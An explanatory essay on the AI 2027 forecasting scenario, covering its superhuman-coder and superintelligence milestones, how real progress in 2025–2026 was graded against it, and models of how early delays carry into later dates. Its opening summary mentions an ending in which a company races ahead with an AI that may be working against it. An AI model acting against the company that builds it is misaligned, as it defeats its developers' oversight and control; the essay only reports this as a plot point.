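# How early delays in AI 2027 affect its superhuman-coder and superintelligence dates

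## What does AI 2027 date, and what do its milestones mean?

*AI 2027* is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence in under three years. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who founded the group, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts as a story. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its successive models, Agent-0 to Agent-5. The chapters cover several months each in 2025 and 2026 and one month each in 2027. In October 2027 the plot splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on with an AI that may be working against it, and in the other it slows down. The dates below come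 from the race ending, which the authors finished first.

Two of the story's technical supplements concern dates. One estimates when AI will take over coding, and the other estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. The story's dates don't come only from these supplements. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland recalled that the first draft dates from early 2024 and that its overall timing matched Kokotajlo's median at the time. Moving the plot by a year or two later on would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team mostly left it alone. The early 2027 starting point therefore comes largely from 2024, though the takeoff estimates from the April 2025 forecasting work did influence the gaps between milestones.

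### The chain of milestones

The first milestone is the superhuman coder (SC). *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as a system that a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run as 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Coding here means building and running AI research experiments, but not choosing which experiments to run, a skill known as research taste. In the story, Agent-3 reaches this level in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

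The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) adds research taste to the coding ability of the superhuman coder (SC), and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is far better than any human at both. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far better than any human at every cognitive task. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) list the month in which the story reaches each milestone and their own median estimate, assuming that SC arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow afterwards.

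| Milestone | Meaning in April 2025 | Month in the story | Median estimate, given SC in March 2027 (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | Does the best engineer's coding, 30 times faster and in many copies | March 2027 | Assumed |
| SAR | Does the best AI researcher's whole job, 30 times faster and in many copies | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SIAR | Stands twice as far above the best researcher as the best stands above the median one | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
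| ASI | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

(The chapter that introduces Agent-4 as the superhuman AI researcher is the one for September 2027, a month later than the supplement's date. Nothing below turns on the difference.)

Takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, lasts nine months in the story and thirteen in the median estimate. So even if the superhuman coder arrived exactly on schedule, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave less than even odds to superintelligence by December 2027. The 80% ranges also widen quickly. The range for the superhuman AI researcher covers one year, while the range for superintelligence runs from three months after the superhuman coder to some time in the next century. A lag of a few months in 2025 is small compared with that range. The lag can still be informative,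 but the uncertainty limits how precisely anyone can say how it affected the superintelligence date.

### How AI research speeds itself up

In the first half of the story, AI improves mostly because companies buy more chips and people find better algorithms. The second half depends on a feedback loop in which each AI helps researchers build the next one sooner, and the next one helps even more.

AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic research with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks researchers would need without AI to make the progress they make in one week with it. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. It is 2 with the last version of Agent-1, 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027, and 4 with the superhuman coder in March. By August it is 25, and in September Agent-4 raises it to about 50, or roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week.

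The multiplier at the SC stage is only 4 in the story (5 in the supplement) because the other parts of research limit overall speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an SC would make coding about 100 times faster, but experiments still have to run on a limited stock of chips, and people still have to choose them and interpret the results. After March 2027, the multiplier rises mainly because research taste improves, and better choices get more out of each experiment. To estimate the calendar time between two milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how long humans alone would need, then use the multiplier to shorten that time. Their typical figure for the step from SC to SAR is four years of human work, which shrinks to about four months.

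Each improvement in algorithms, however, tends to be harder to find than the last, so the loop keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project's later model of the same events, likewise states that a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI capability to take less time than the one before.

The multiplier covers only algorithms. AI 2027 estimates that about half of past progress came from algorithms and half from more compute, so in a footnote it converts the fourfold speedup of March 2027 into a rough doubling of overall progress. By the same arithmetic, the 1.5 multiplier of early 2026 makes overall progress only about a quarter faster. In the scenario, AI was barely speeding up AI research in 2025, so a lag that year is mostly evidence about chips, human research and the difficulty of the problems,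 and only indirect evidence about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

### The most likely year and the median

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, rather than their median, the date by which they put the probability at 50%. They added a note explaining this to the scenario's front page in November 2025. Alexander had said much the same at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the plot in 2027 because 2027 was still his mode and because, as Alexander admitted, changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

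In April 2025, the median forecast for SC was 2028 for both Kokotajlo and Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines supplement with Lifland. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. The median for three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch was 2033.

The mode and median of a forecast differ when it has a long right tail. For example, a hypothetical forecast might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 30%, and the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Technology forecasts often have this shape because a milestone can be early by a year or two at most but late by decades. A story built step by step, by asking each time what would most plausibly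 happen next, also tends to give a date earlier than the median, because a step that goes well saves some months while a real obstacle can add years.

Slippage can be measured from the scenario's dates or from a forecaster's own earlier median, and the results can differ widely. By January 2026, Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, was the start of 2035. That is more than seven years later than the scenario's 2027, but only about three and a half years later than his April 2025 median of 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes articles in the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror for comparing the old mode with the new model's output and reporting the whole difference as a delay. The group conceded that it had not displayed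 its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

Progress can be slower than in AI 2027 and still be faster than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts implied. If events moved at a steady 80% of the scenario's speed, within the 70–90% range that the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder (SC) would stretch to about 29, and SC would arrive around September 2027. That is six months later than in the scenario, but most of a year before Kokotajlo's April 2025 median and nearly three years before Lifland's. A forecaster with a 2030 median who expected that pace to hold would have reason to move that date earlier.

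### Milestones that changed after publication

In December 2025 the group merged its two April models into one and changed its headline milestone from SC to the Automated Coder (AC). A company has an AC when it could go as fast with coding AIs and no human coders as it would with human coders and no AI. SC is a much higher standard, because the AI has to match an imaginary workforce in which every coder is as good as the best one, works 30 times as fast and exists in 30 copies. The factor of 30 is easy to misread. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, at first thought it helped the AI, which would have made SC the easier target, and Lifland had to explain it again.

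An AC should therefore come before an SC, but how long before is uncertain. As a rough guide, Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 timelines model estimated that a capable coding AI would take a median of four months to become fast and cheap enough to qualify as an SC, with an 80% interval from two weeks to two and a half years.

The December 2025 definition of SAR drops the requirement for thirtyfold speed and numbers. An SAR must qualify as an AC and have research taste as good as that of a project whose researchers were all as skilled as the best one. For general ability, the AI Futures Project added top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In practice, a system qualifies if it could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The group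 usually uses TED-AI as its stand-in for AGI. ASI must exceed the best human at those jobs by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional.

The April 2025 table has no row for TED-AI. The closest match in the story is probably November 2027, when Agent-5 can quickly teach itself to outperform top experts in fields it wasn't specially trained in.

Because of these changes, comparing dates for different milestones can mislead. A forecast of AC for March 2027 would look on schedule, since the story has SC in the same month, but it would imply that SC arrives some months late. Comparing a TED-AI date with the story's SC date overstates the delay, because it counts part of the takeoff as delay. Lifland's April 2025 medians had a year between SC and AGI.

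### What a late start could do to the later dates

A lag of a few months in 2025 and early 2026 could delay later milestones by the same amount, by more, or by almost nothing. The pass-through is the number of months that a later milestone moves for each month of early lag. In the example where SC arrives six months late, in September 2027, superintelligence also moves by six months, to June 2028, if takeoff still lasts nine months. The pass-through is then 1. If whatever slowed the approach to SC also slows the research after it, so that takeoff too runs at 80% speed, takeoff lasts a little over eleven months and superintelligence slips to August 2028, which is a pass-through of about 1.4. If the cause was temporary and the loop makes up the lost time once it starts, the superintelligence date barely moves and the pass-through is close to 0.

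The takeoff supplement cannot show on its own how a later superhuman coder (SC) would change the dates that follow, because every date in it assumes an SC in March 2027. That assumption also affects how fast later progress should be expected to go. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most obstacles capable of blocking a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have blocked an SC, so an SC that arrives on time is evidence that few obstacles remain, and a late one is weaker evidence. Lifland argued on AXRP that if AI masters coding with little compute and few new algorithms, the later steps probably need little as well, so an early SC and a fast takeoff tend to go together. This supports a pass-through above 1, meaning that a delay to the SC would delay superintelligence by more than the same amount. Kokotajlo was less sure. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, he wrote that part of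 him expected the reverse, an extremely fast takeoff if coding automation comes late, because there will be so many more chips by then.

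## How far has reality lagged behind the scenario?

The most detailed measurements of the lag come from the forecasters themselves. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with actual outcomes and concluded that progress was running at roughly 65% of the depicted pace. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and estimated about 75%, with a range of 70 to 90%. These figures are averages over varied measures, including coding tests, chips, company valuations and estimates of how much AI helps researchers. The individual results in February ranged from 17% to over 100%, so the lag depends a good deal on which measure one uses.

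### From a prediction to a pace

For each number, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. (This differs from the progress multiplier.) A pace of 1 means reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as the scenario.

OpenAI's valuation is the simplest example. The company was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of the scenario's two to three, so reality moved at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace. Lifland later put the pace at 44%.

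The February grading covered 15 predictions, seven of them about compute. The mean pace across all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%, both well above the headline figure. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these figures gave compute too much weight, because they are mainly uncertain about how much capability a given amount of compute will produce, and they can track capability directly. So they summarized each category first and then combined the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%.

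The reason for this choice is sensible, but the choice lowers the answer by ten points or more because compute had mostly kept pace with the scenario. With only five or six categories, one very low grade also has a large effect on the average. A grade of 17% in place of 90% lowers the mean by 12 to 15 points.

| Indicator | In AI 2027 | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding test) | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
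| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
| Compute | Rapid growth in chips and training runs | Similar growth, but probably no much larger training run | Mostly on pace |
| Time horizon, against a central run of the April 2025 model | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly faster growth | 104% |
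| Time horizon, against the curve on the published graph | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slower growth | 66% |
| Uplift to AI software research | A rise from an overestimated starting level | A rise from a lower level | 17% |

### Coding tests, money and chips

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In AI 2027, coding agents gain 13 percentage points on it by mid-2025. The best real model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, gained 2.5 points, about a fifth as much.

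Other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzed a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field and inclined to expect human-level machines soon. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual best was 80.9%. But this was the only one of the survey's five benchmarks on which they clearly expected too much. They underestimated progress on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and on Cybench, which uses problems from cybersecurity competitions (62% forecast, 82% actual). Their forecasts for mathematics and for open-ended machine learning problems were almost exact.

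Epoch AI could not fully explain the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty questions probably make up only 5 to 10% of the test, and models have collectively solved 87% of the problems, so scores had room to rise. The miss may partly be chance. A grading that relies on this one benchmark would therefore probably overstate how far AI capabilities in general had fallen behind the scenario.

OpenAI's annualized revenue, by contrast, was slightly ahead of the scenario. The survey's forecasters underestimated revenue by much more. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the three companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

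According to Lifland, within a few months of the February grading the leading companies' valuations were close to the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026. Because valuation went from 44% to roughly on schedule so quickly, it is a poor measure of a steady pace. Valuations change mostly when a company raises money, so a single funding round can sharply improve the grade.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that compute growth was mostly on pace with the scenario, except possibly in the size of training runs. Their best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure of this estimate, and companies disclose little about training compute. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-0 with about 50 times the compute of GPT-4 and builds data centers for a run ten times larger than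 Agent-0's.

### One month late, or a fifth slower?

An earlier check found a much smaller lag. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong from early October, reported that the scenario's predictions for August had come true in September and that reality was behind by "weeks, not months". The evidence was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September. It scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on OSWorld, compared with 85% and 65% in the scenario. A few days later, an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70% on OSWorld.

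Some of the disagreement with the February grading is about how to score the tests. *Checking in on AI-2027* credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% on SWE-bench Verified in August, while Lifland and Kokotajlo credit the same model with 74.5%. The higher score comes from letting the model make many attempts at each problem and having a second model pick the best. From the scenario's starting point of 72%, the higher score covers about three fifths of the predicted gain and the lower about a fifth. One commenter objected that the selection method might not work outside the test, and that running many attempts could cost more than paying a person.

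OSWorld raises a similar problem. The scenario predicted scores on the original test, but the October post used a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. The correction raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to 36% and lowered OpenAI Operator's from 38% to 31%, so there is no simple way to convert scores from one version to the other.

Even if one accepts the post's scores, a month is a large part of such a short period. Sonnet 4.5 arrived almost six months after AI 2027. The scenario allowed five months if "August" means the end of August, which makes the pace about 83%, or four months if it means the start, which makes it about 67%. Another commenter found that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose 12 points in six months, where the scenario implied 15 in five, so progress was a third slower. The estimate of a one-month lag is therefore consistent with a pace of 65 to 85%, and the two give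 different dates only when extrapolated to 2027.

### Two curves for the time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared progress in the time horizon for coding tasks at 80% success with two of their earlier projections. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their April 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published with the scenario.

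The published graph contained an error, and even the intended curve did not come from running the model. Lifland had extended METR's trend by assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, for example, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.9. The doubling times add up to about 27 months, at which point the curve goes to infinity. Lifland chose 15% so that the curve would reach SC at about the right time. He had planned to replace the curve with a run of the model but ran out of time before the launch.

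A physicist who writes as titotal later showed that the curve lay at the very edge of the model's runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agreed that they should have paid more attention to the paths their model generated.

Events were still consistent with a superhuman coder in March 2027 when compared with the model's own run, which is the better test. This result is weak, however, because the April 2025 model had faults, including a bug that made its median superhuman-coder date about nine months too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo added that the pace would have been between 0.66 and 1.04 if they had made their predictions with their newer model.

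The choice of model matters even more for later checks. In a central run of the old model with AI 2027's dates, the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is about three working weeks. In a run of the newer model, adjusted by hand to match the same dates, it is about a year. An AI with a three-month horizon at that point would be well ahead of the scenario under the old model and well behind it under the newer one.

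### Why uplift scored 17%

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software, received the lowest grade in February, at 17%. One critic took this to mean that uplift was at 17% of the predicted level. Since uplift drives the scenario's feedback loop, the critic argued that the headline figure of 65% made reality look much closer to AI 2027 than it was.

The 17% figure is almost certainly a pace multiplier of 0.17, meaning that progress has moved at 17% of the predicted speed. Lifland replied that the figure describes the pace of change. He described progress as "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a pace of 83%, but he and Kokotajlo both treated the grade as very low. The figure cannot be the level, because 17% of the scenario's early 2026 multiplier of 1.5 is about 0.26, which would mean that AI had made research almost four times slower.

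The number is so low because the grading still starts from the original, higher estimate of uplift in early 2025. After AI 2027 came out, METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered that estimate.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the forecasters had put uplift at 1.3 in April 2025 and predicted 1.6 by the end of the year, but now think it rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Uplift grew by 0.3, as they predicted. But measured from the original 1.3, it grew by only 0.05, which is 17% of the predicted gain. Kokotajlo described the real situation in much the same way, saying that the line rises about as steeply as they had expected but is lower throughout.

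The 17% gives almost no information about how fast uplift was growing in 2025, but it does reflect a real lag in the level of uplift, which affects when AI takes over coding. Kokotajlo's median estimate in August 2026 was that the part of coding uplift above 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, if that part is half of what people believed at some date, uplift reaches every later level five months later than they expected.

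### The August regrade

Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their February post saying that the pace looked more like 75% as of July 2026. The fuller August regrade gives a range of estimates, which vary with the choice of metrics and how they are averaged.

The AI Futures Project also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and it left out the leading Chinese company's compute budget because it had too little data. It graded uplift from publicly available AI separately from uplift inside the companies, whereas the February grading had used one estimate for both.

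These changes make it hard to read the rise from 65% to 75% as an acceleration. One of the dropped predictions was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified. A later commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that models passed that score ten to twelve months after the target date. If the target was the end of August 2025, a gain predicted to take five months took 15 to 17, or roughly 30% of the predicted pace. Removing that prediction would raise the benchmark average, but removing compute predictions that were mostly on schedule could have the opposite effect on the overall figure, so the net effect is unclear. Some of the improvement was real, since revenue had pulled further ahead and valuation had caught up. Other evidence is needed to estimate how much AI progress itself sped up during 2026.

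The largest error in August was about public attention to AI, which the AI Futures Project had measured with a survey that showed no increase. Kokotajlo later accepted that public attention may not belong in the calculation, because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have raised the average pace.

In 2025, the scenario's descriptions of events were more accurate than its numbers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of those events to be on pace. But the race between American companies was closer than in the story, with leads of up to two months rather than three to nine. The chapter for mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China merges its AI projects and pours resources into chips, but the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of that by August. The gap between Chinese and American models was seven months, close to the six in the story.

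### Which indicators bear on the later milestones?

Valuation has little bearing on when AI will automate research. It reflects what investors expect, so it partly depends on the same kind of forecasts that the grading is meant to test. A high valuation helps a company buy chips, but the compute predictions already cover those chips.

Compute matters more, because experiments need chips and a shortage would slow research even after AI has taken over the coding. Compute was mostly on schedule, so a chip shortage doesn't explain the 2025 lag well. But a company could have all the chips in the scenario and still get less capable AI from them, which is Lifland and Kokotajlo's main uncertainty.

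Benchmark scores measure capability directly, but they have done little to show whether a fast transition is likely. In the survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later. Someone can expect high scores and still think real research will take decades to automate. Epoch AI points out that even a benchmark built around AI research consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code. Hitting a benchmark target, or missing it by some months, is therefore weak evidence about superintelligence.

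The AI Futures Project itself relied on three indicators in August 2026 to forecast the Automated Coder (AC): time horizon, revenue and coding uplift.

- Time horizon is the easiest of the three to measure, but nobody knows what horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite one would be enough.
- Revenue shows that customers find AI useful. It also rises when a company devotes more of its chips to serving customers or earns a higher margin on them, neither of which brings an AC closer.
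- Coding uplift got the most weight. It is tied closely to what an AC is, and forecasters can at least estimate the level an AC would need; Kokotajlo's median was a factor of 20.

Uplift is hard to measure. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave estimates averaging 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2. These estimates are so far apart that revising the figure for current uplift can easily outweigh a year of measured progress, as it did in the February grading.

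The gradings are even less informative about the steps after AC, because they do not track research taste. The scenario's later speedup depends mainly on taste, so AI 2027 could be on schedule for coding and still be wrong about the months that follow. In August, the AI Futures Project had only preliminary results on taste, from P-Zero Research. In those results, Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as human experts on tests of research taste with checkable answers.

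## When does a lag carry over, grow or shrink?

To turn a measured lag into new dates, a forecaster has to assume that the lag will stay constant, grow or shrink. By the count of one commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027*, the coding-test results of September 2025 came five months after the scenario's publication instead of the predicted four. If the lag stays at one month, the events that AI 2027 places in January 2027 will happen in February. If everything takes 25% longer, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become about 26, and the same events happen in June.

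### Shifting and stretching

Under a constant shift, every later milestone slips by the time already lost. If the scenario places a milestone T months after publication and events are running L months behind, the milestone arrives after T + L months. Under proportional stretching, events progress at a constant fraction p of the scenario's speed, so the milestone arrives after T/p months. The lag, T/p − T, is larger for later milestones.

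Both rules start from the 65% pace in the February 2026 grading. At that pace, real events had covered about 5.9 months of the scenario (0.65 × 9) by the end of 2025, nine months after publication, which put them about three months behind. A constant shift would add those three months to every later date.

Lifland and Kokotajlo stretched the dates instead. They treated takeoff as filling all of 2027, from about month 21 to month 32, so their takeoff starts two months before the scenario's superhuman coder (SC). At 65% speed, month 21 becomes about month 32 and month 32 becomes about month 49, so takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The three-month lag grows to about 11 months by the start of takeoff and about 17 by the end.

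| Assumption | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 as published | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| Constant shift of three months | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| Steady 90% pace | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| Steady 75% pace | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| Steady 65% pace | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 65% pace, adjusted for slower growth in compute and staff | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

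Stretching also magnifies errors in the measured pace. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated that the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at 60%. That 15-point difference shifts the start of takeoff by about seven months and the end by nearly eleven. The dates also depend on the choice of starting milestone. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put AC in 2028 at a 65% pace, a little later than the table's December 2027. Stretching the 23 months to SC instead gives March 2028, which fits the update's date.

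Measuring the lag more than once can help distinguish the two rules, because the lag keeps growing under a stretch but not under a shift. A 65% pace to the end of 2025 implies a lag of about three months. The 75% pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo reported for July 2026 implies about four months by then, whereas a steady 65% would have produced more than five. At face value, the lag had almost stopped growing, which looks more like a shift. But the comparison is shaky, because the AI Futures Project changed the list of predictions between its two full gradings.

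For uplift, the 17% pace from February mostly reflects a revised starting estimate. The AI Futures Project put uplift in late 2025 about where it had originally put early 2025, which leaves it most of a year behind. If uplift grows from there as fast as the forecasters expected, the lag stays the same and takeoff starts around autumn 2027. Stretching the timeline at the 17% pace instead turns 21 months into 124 and delays takeoff to 2035, a date that is hard to take seriously.

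Using a single pace also means assuming that everything in the scenario slows down together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI-driven acceleration, the speedup of overall progress from AI's own work, was five months ahead of the scenario in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had put overall progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

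### The adjustment for slower growth

Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the stretched dates of late 2027 to mid-2029 were too early. They expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years, which would slow progress apart from any help from AI.

To estimate the effect, they first set the parameters of the AI Futures Model so that takeoff fell on the stretched dates with no slowdown in compute or staff. They then restored the expected slowdown, changing nothing else, and takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

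The slowdown therefore delays the start of takeoff by about half a year and the end by about a year. In AI 2027, takeoff is over before the end of 2027. In the stretched version, much of the same work falls in 2028 and 2029, when compute and staff are growing more slowly, so it takes longer and runs further into the slow years. Takeoff lasts eleven months in the scenario, about a year and a half after stretching, and two years with the slowdown included.

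Lifland and Kokotajlo caution that they calculated a slowdown in the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency), which doesn't necessarily look like slower progress to an observer. They also caution that their model leaves out AI's help in designing better chips, which would shorten takeoff.

Both versions of the projection make the strong assumption that takeoff also runs at the 65% pace. The 65% comes from 2025, when people did nearly all the research, whereas AI does most of it during takeoff. If the slowness ended when takeoff began, superintelligence would arrive around November 2028, 11 months late instead of 17, without any adjustment for compute and staff.

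### One-off delays and lasting slowness

To see how a feedback loop treats a delay, suppose that the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. Let C stand for capability and f(C) for the speed of progress at that capability:

dC/dt = f(C)

The left side is the rate at which capability rises over time. The equation describes the feedback loop with compute held fixed, as Davidson (2026) does in *Updates from METR report*.

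The time needed to get from one level of capability to another is the sum of the times spent at every level in between, or the integral of dC/f(C), where f(C) is the rate of progress at capability C. This sum doesn't depend on the calendar date, so a company that reaches some level three months late reaches every later level three months late, whether the feedback is weak or very strong.

Lasting slowness changes f itself. In the simplest case, proportional stretching, progress at every level of capability runs at a fraction p of the expected speed. The equation becomes dC/dt = p × f(C), and every step takes 1/p times as long. Progress could also start at the expected speed, with AI's growing ability then speeding up research less than expected.

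To put numbers on these cases, let f(C) be the simple function e^(kC), where C is capability measured in years of progress at 2025 speed, starting from zero. Research speed starts at 1, or one year of progress per year, and the feedback parameter k sets how steeply it rises with capability. With k = 0.5, research runs about 1.6 times as fast after one year's worth of progress and 2.7 times as fast after two.

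Solving the equation gives the time needed to reach capability C as (1 − e^(−kC))/k years. This time approaches 1/k but never exceeds it, so modeled capability becomes infinite after 1/k years, which is 2 years when k = 0.5 and 2.5 years when k = 0.4. Real capability would not become infinite, but this date is a convenient proxy for the end of takeoff.

Weakening the feedback by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, thus delays the runaway by six months. If AI starts with three months less progress, so that C begins at −0.25, the delay is only 3.2 months. The extra 0.2 months arises because progress is slightly slower at the lower level. If three months pass with no progress at all, the delay is exactly three months.

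The table gives the number of months needed to reach each level.

| Progress made, in years at 2025 speed | On time (k = 0.5) | Three months lost at the start | Weaker feedback (k = 0.4) | 80% speed at every level (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Runaway | 24 | 27 | 30 | 30 |

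Weaker feedback and 80% speed both end six months late, but after the first year's worth of progress, weaker feedback is only two weeks behind, while 80% speed is more than two months behind. Each month of lag at that point becomes a final delay of one month if the time was lost once, about two and a half months if all progress is slow, and about thirteen months if the feedback is weak. AI speeds up AI research in all three cases, so predicting how a lag will change also requires knowing what kind of lag it is.

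Weak feedback is therefore a poor explanation of a three-month lag in 2025, because it would barely have shown up by then. Lost time and general slowness are better candidates. A company loses time, for example, when it postpones a training run and carries it out later. General slowness could come from algorithms that are harder to improve than the forecasters thought. Had 2025 been on schedule, that would have been little reassurance about the strength of the feedback, because a weakness large enough to add half a year to the final date would have been hardly noticeable that early.

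The takeoff supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland holds training compute fixed, so it has its own f(C). They estimate that humans alone would need 4 years to get from the superhuman coder (SC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 19 more to reach the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and 95 more to reach superintelligence. The progress multiplier is 5 at SC, 25 at SAR, 250 at SIAR and 2,000 at superintelligence, and it rises exponentially between milestones.

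These numbers correspond to a k of about 0.4 on the first step, 0.12 on the second and 0.02 on the third. Each further year's worth of progress therefore adds a smaller percentage to the speed than the last, and there is no runaway to infinity. The speed is already so high by then, however, that the 95 years of human work take about two months. At the central values, the steps last about five, four and two months. (Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a slightly shorter first step, because it includes a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR.)

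If SC arrived three months late and these estimates stayed the same, the whole sequence would move by three months. If all the multipliers were a fifth lower, each step would take 25% longer, and takeoff would last about 13 months instead of 10. Halving the speed only between SC and SAR would add five months, while halving it only between SIAR and superintelligence would add two, even though that last step contains four fifths of the human work.

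### Inputs that follow the calendar

The discussion so far has assumed that the speed of AI progress depends only on capability, but some of what drives progress grows over time regardless of how capable AI is. A data center that a company ordered in 2025 may open in 2027 whether or not the models of 2026 meet expectations. In its December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project warned that limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy could slow the growth of inputs and bend the trend in AI progress downwards, while AI's own contribution bends it upwards.

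A factor h(t) that depends on the date can represent such inputs, making the speed dC/dt = h(t) × f(C). A short one-off delay then pushes back the end date by roughly the time lost, multiplied by the value of h when it was lost and divided by the value of h at the end. Time lost while inputs are scarce therefore causes a final delay shorter than the time lost if inputs are plentiful by the end.

In the example with k = 0.5, if outside inputs make research about 15% faster each year, a three-month loss at the start delays the runaway by only 2.3 months. If research at the same level of capability instead becomes about 15% slower each year, the same loss delays it by 4.3 months.

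The supply of chips can make a lag shrink or grow. Researchers run experiments on the stock of chips, which keeps growing even when its growth rate falls, so a later takeoff begins with more chips for experiments. But AI also improves through larger training runs, and that source of progress weakens if the runs grow more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo's adjustment accounts for the progress lost to slower growth in compute and staff, but it does not isolate the benefit of starting later with a larger stock of chips.

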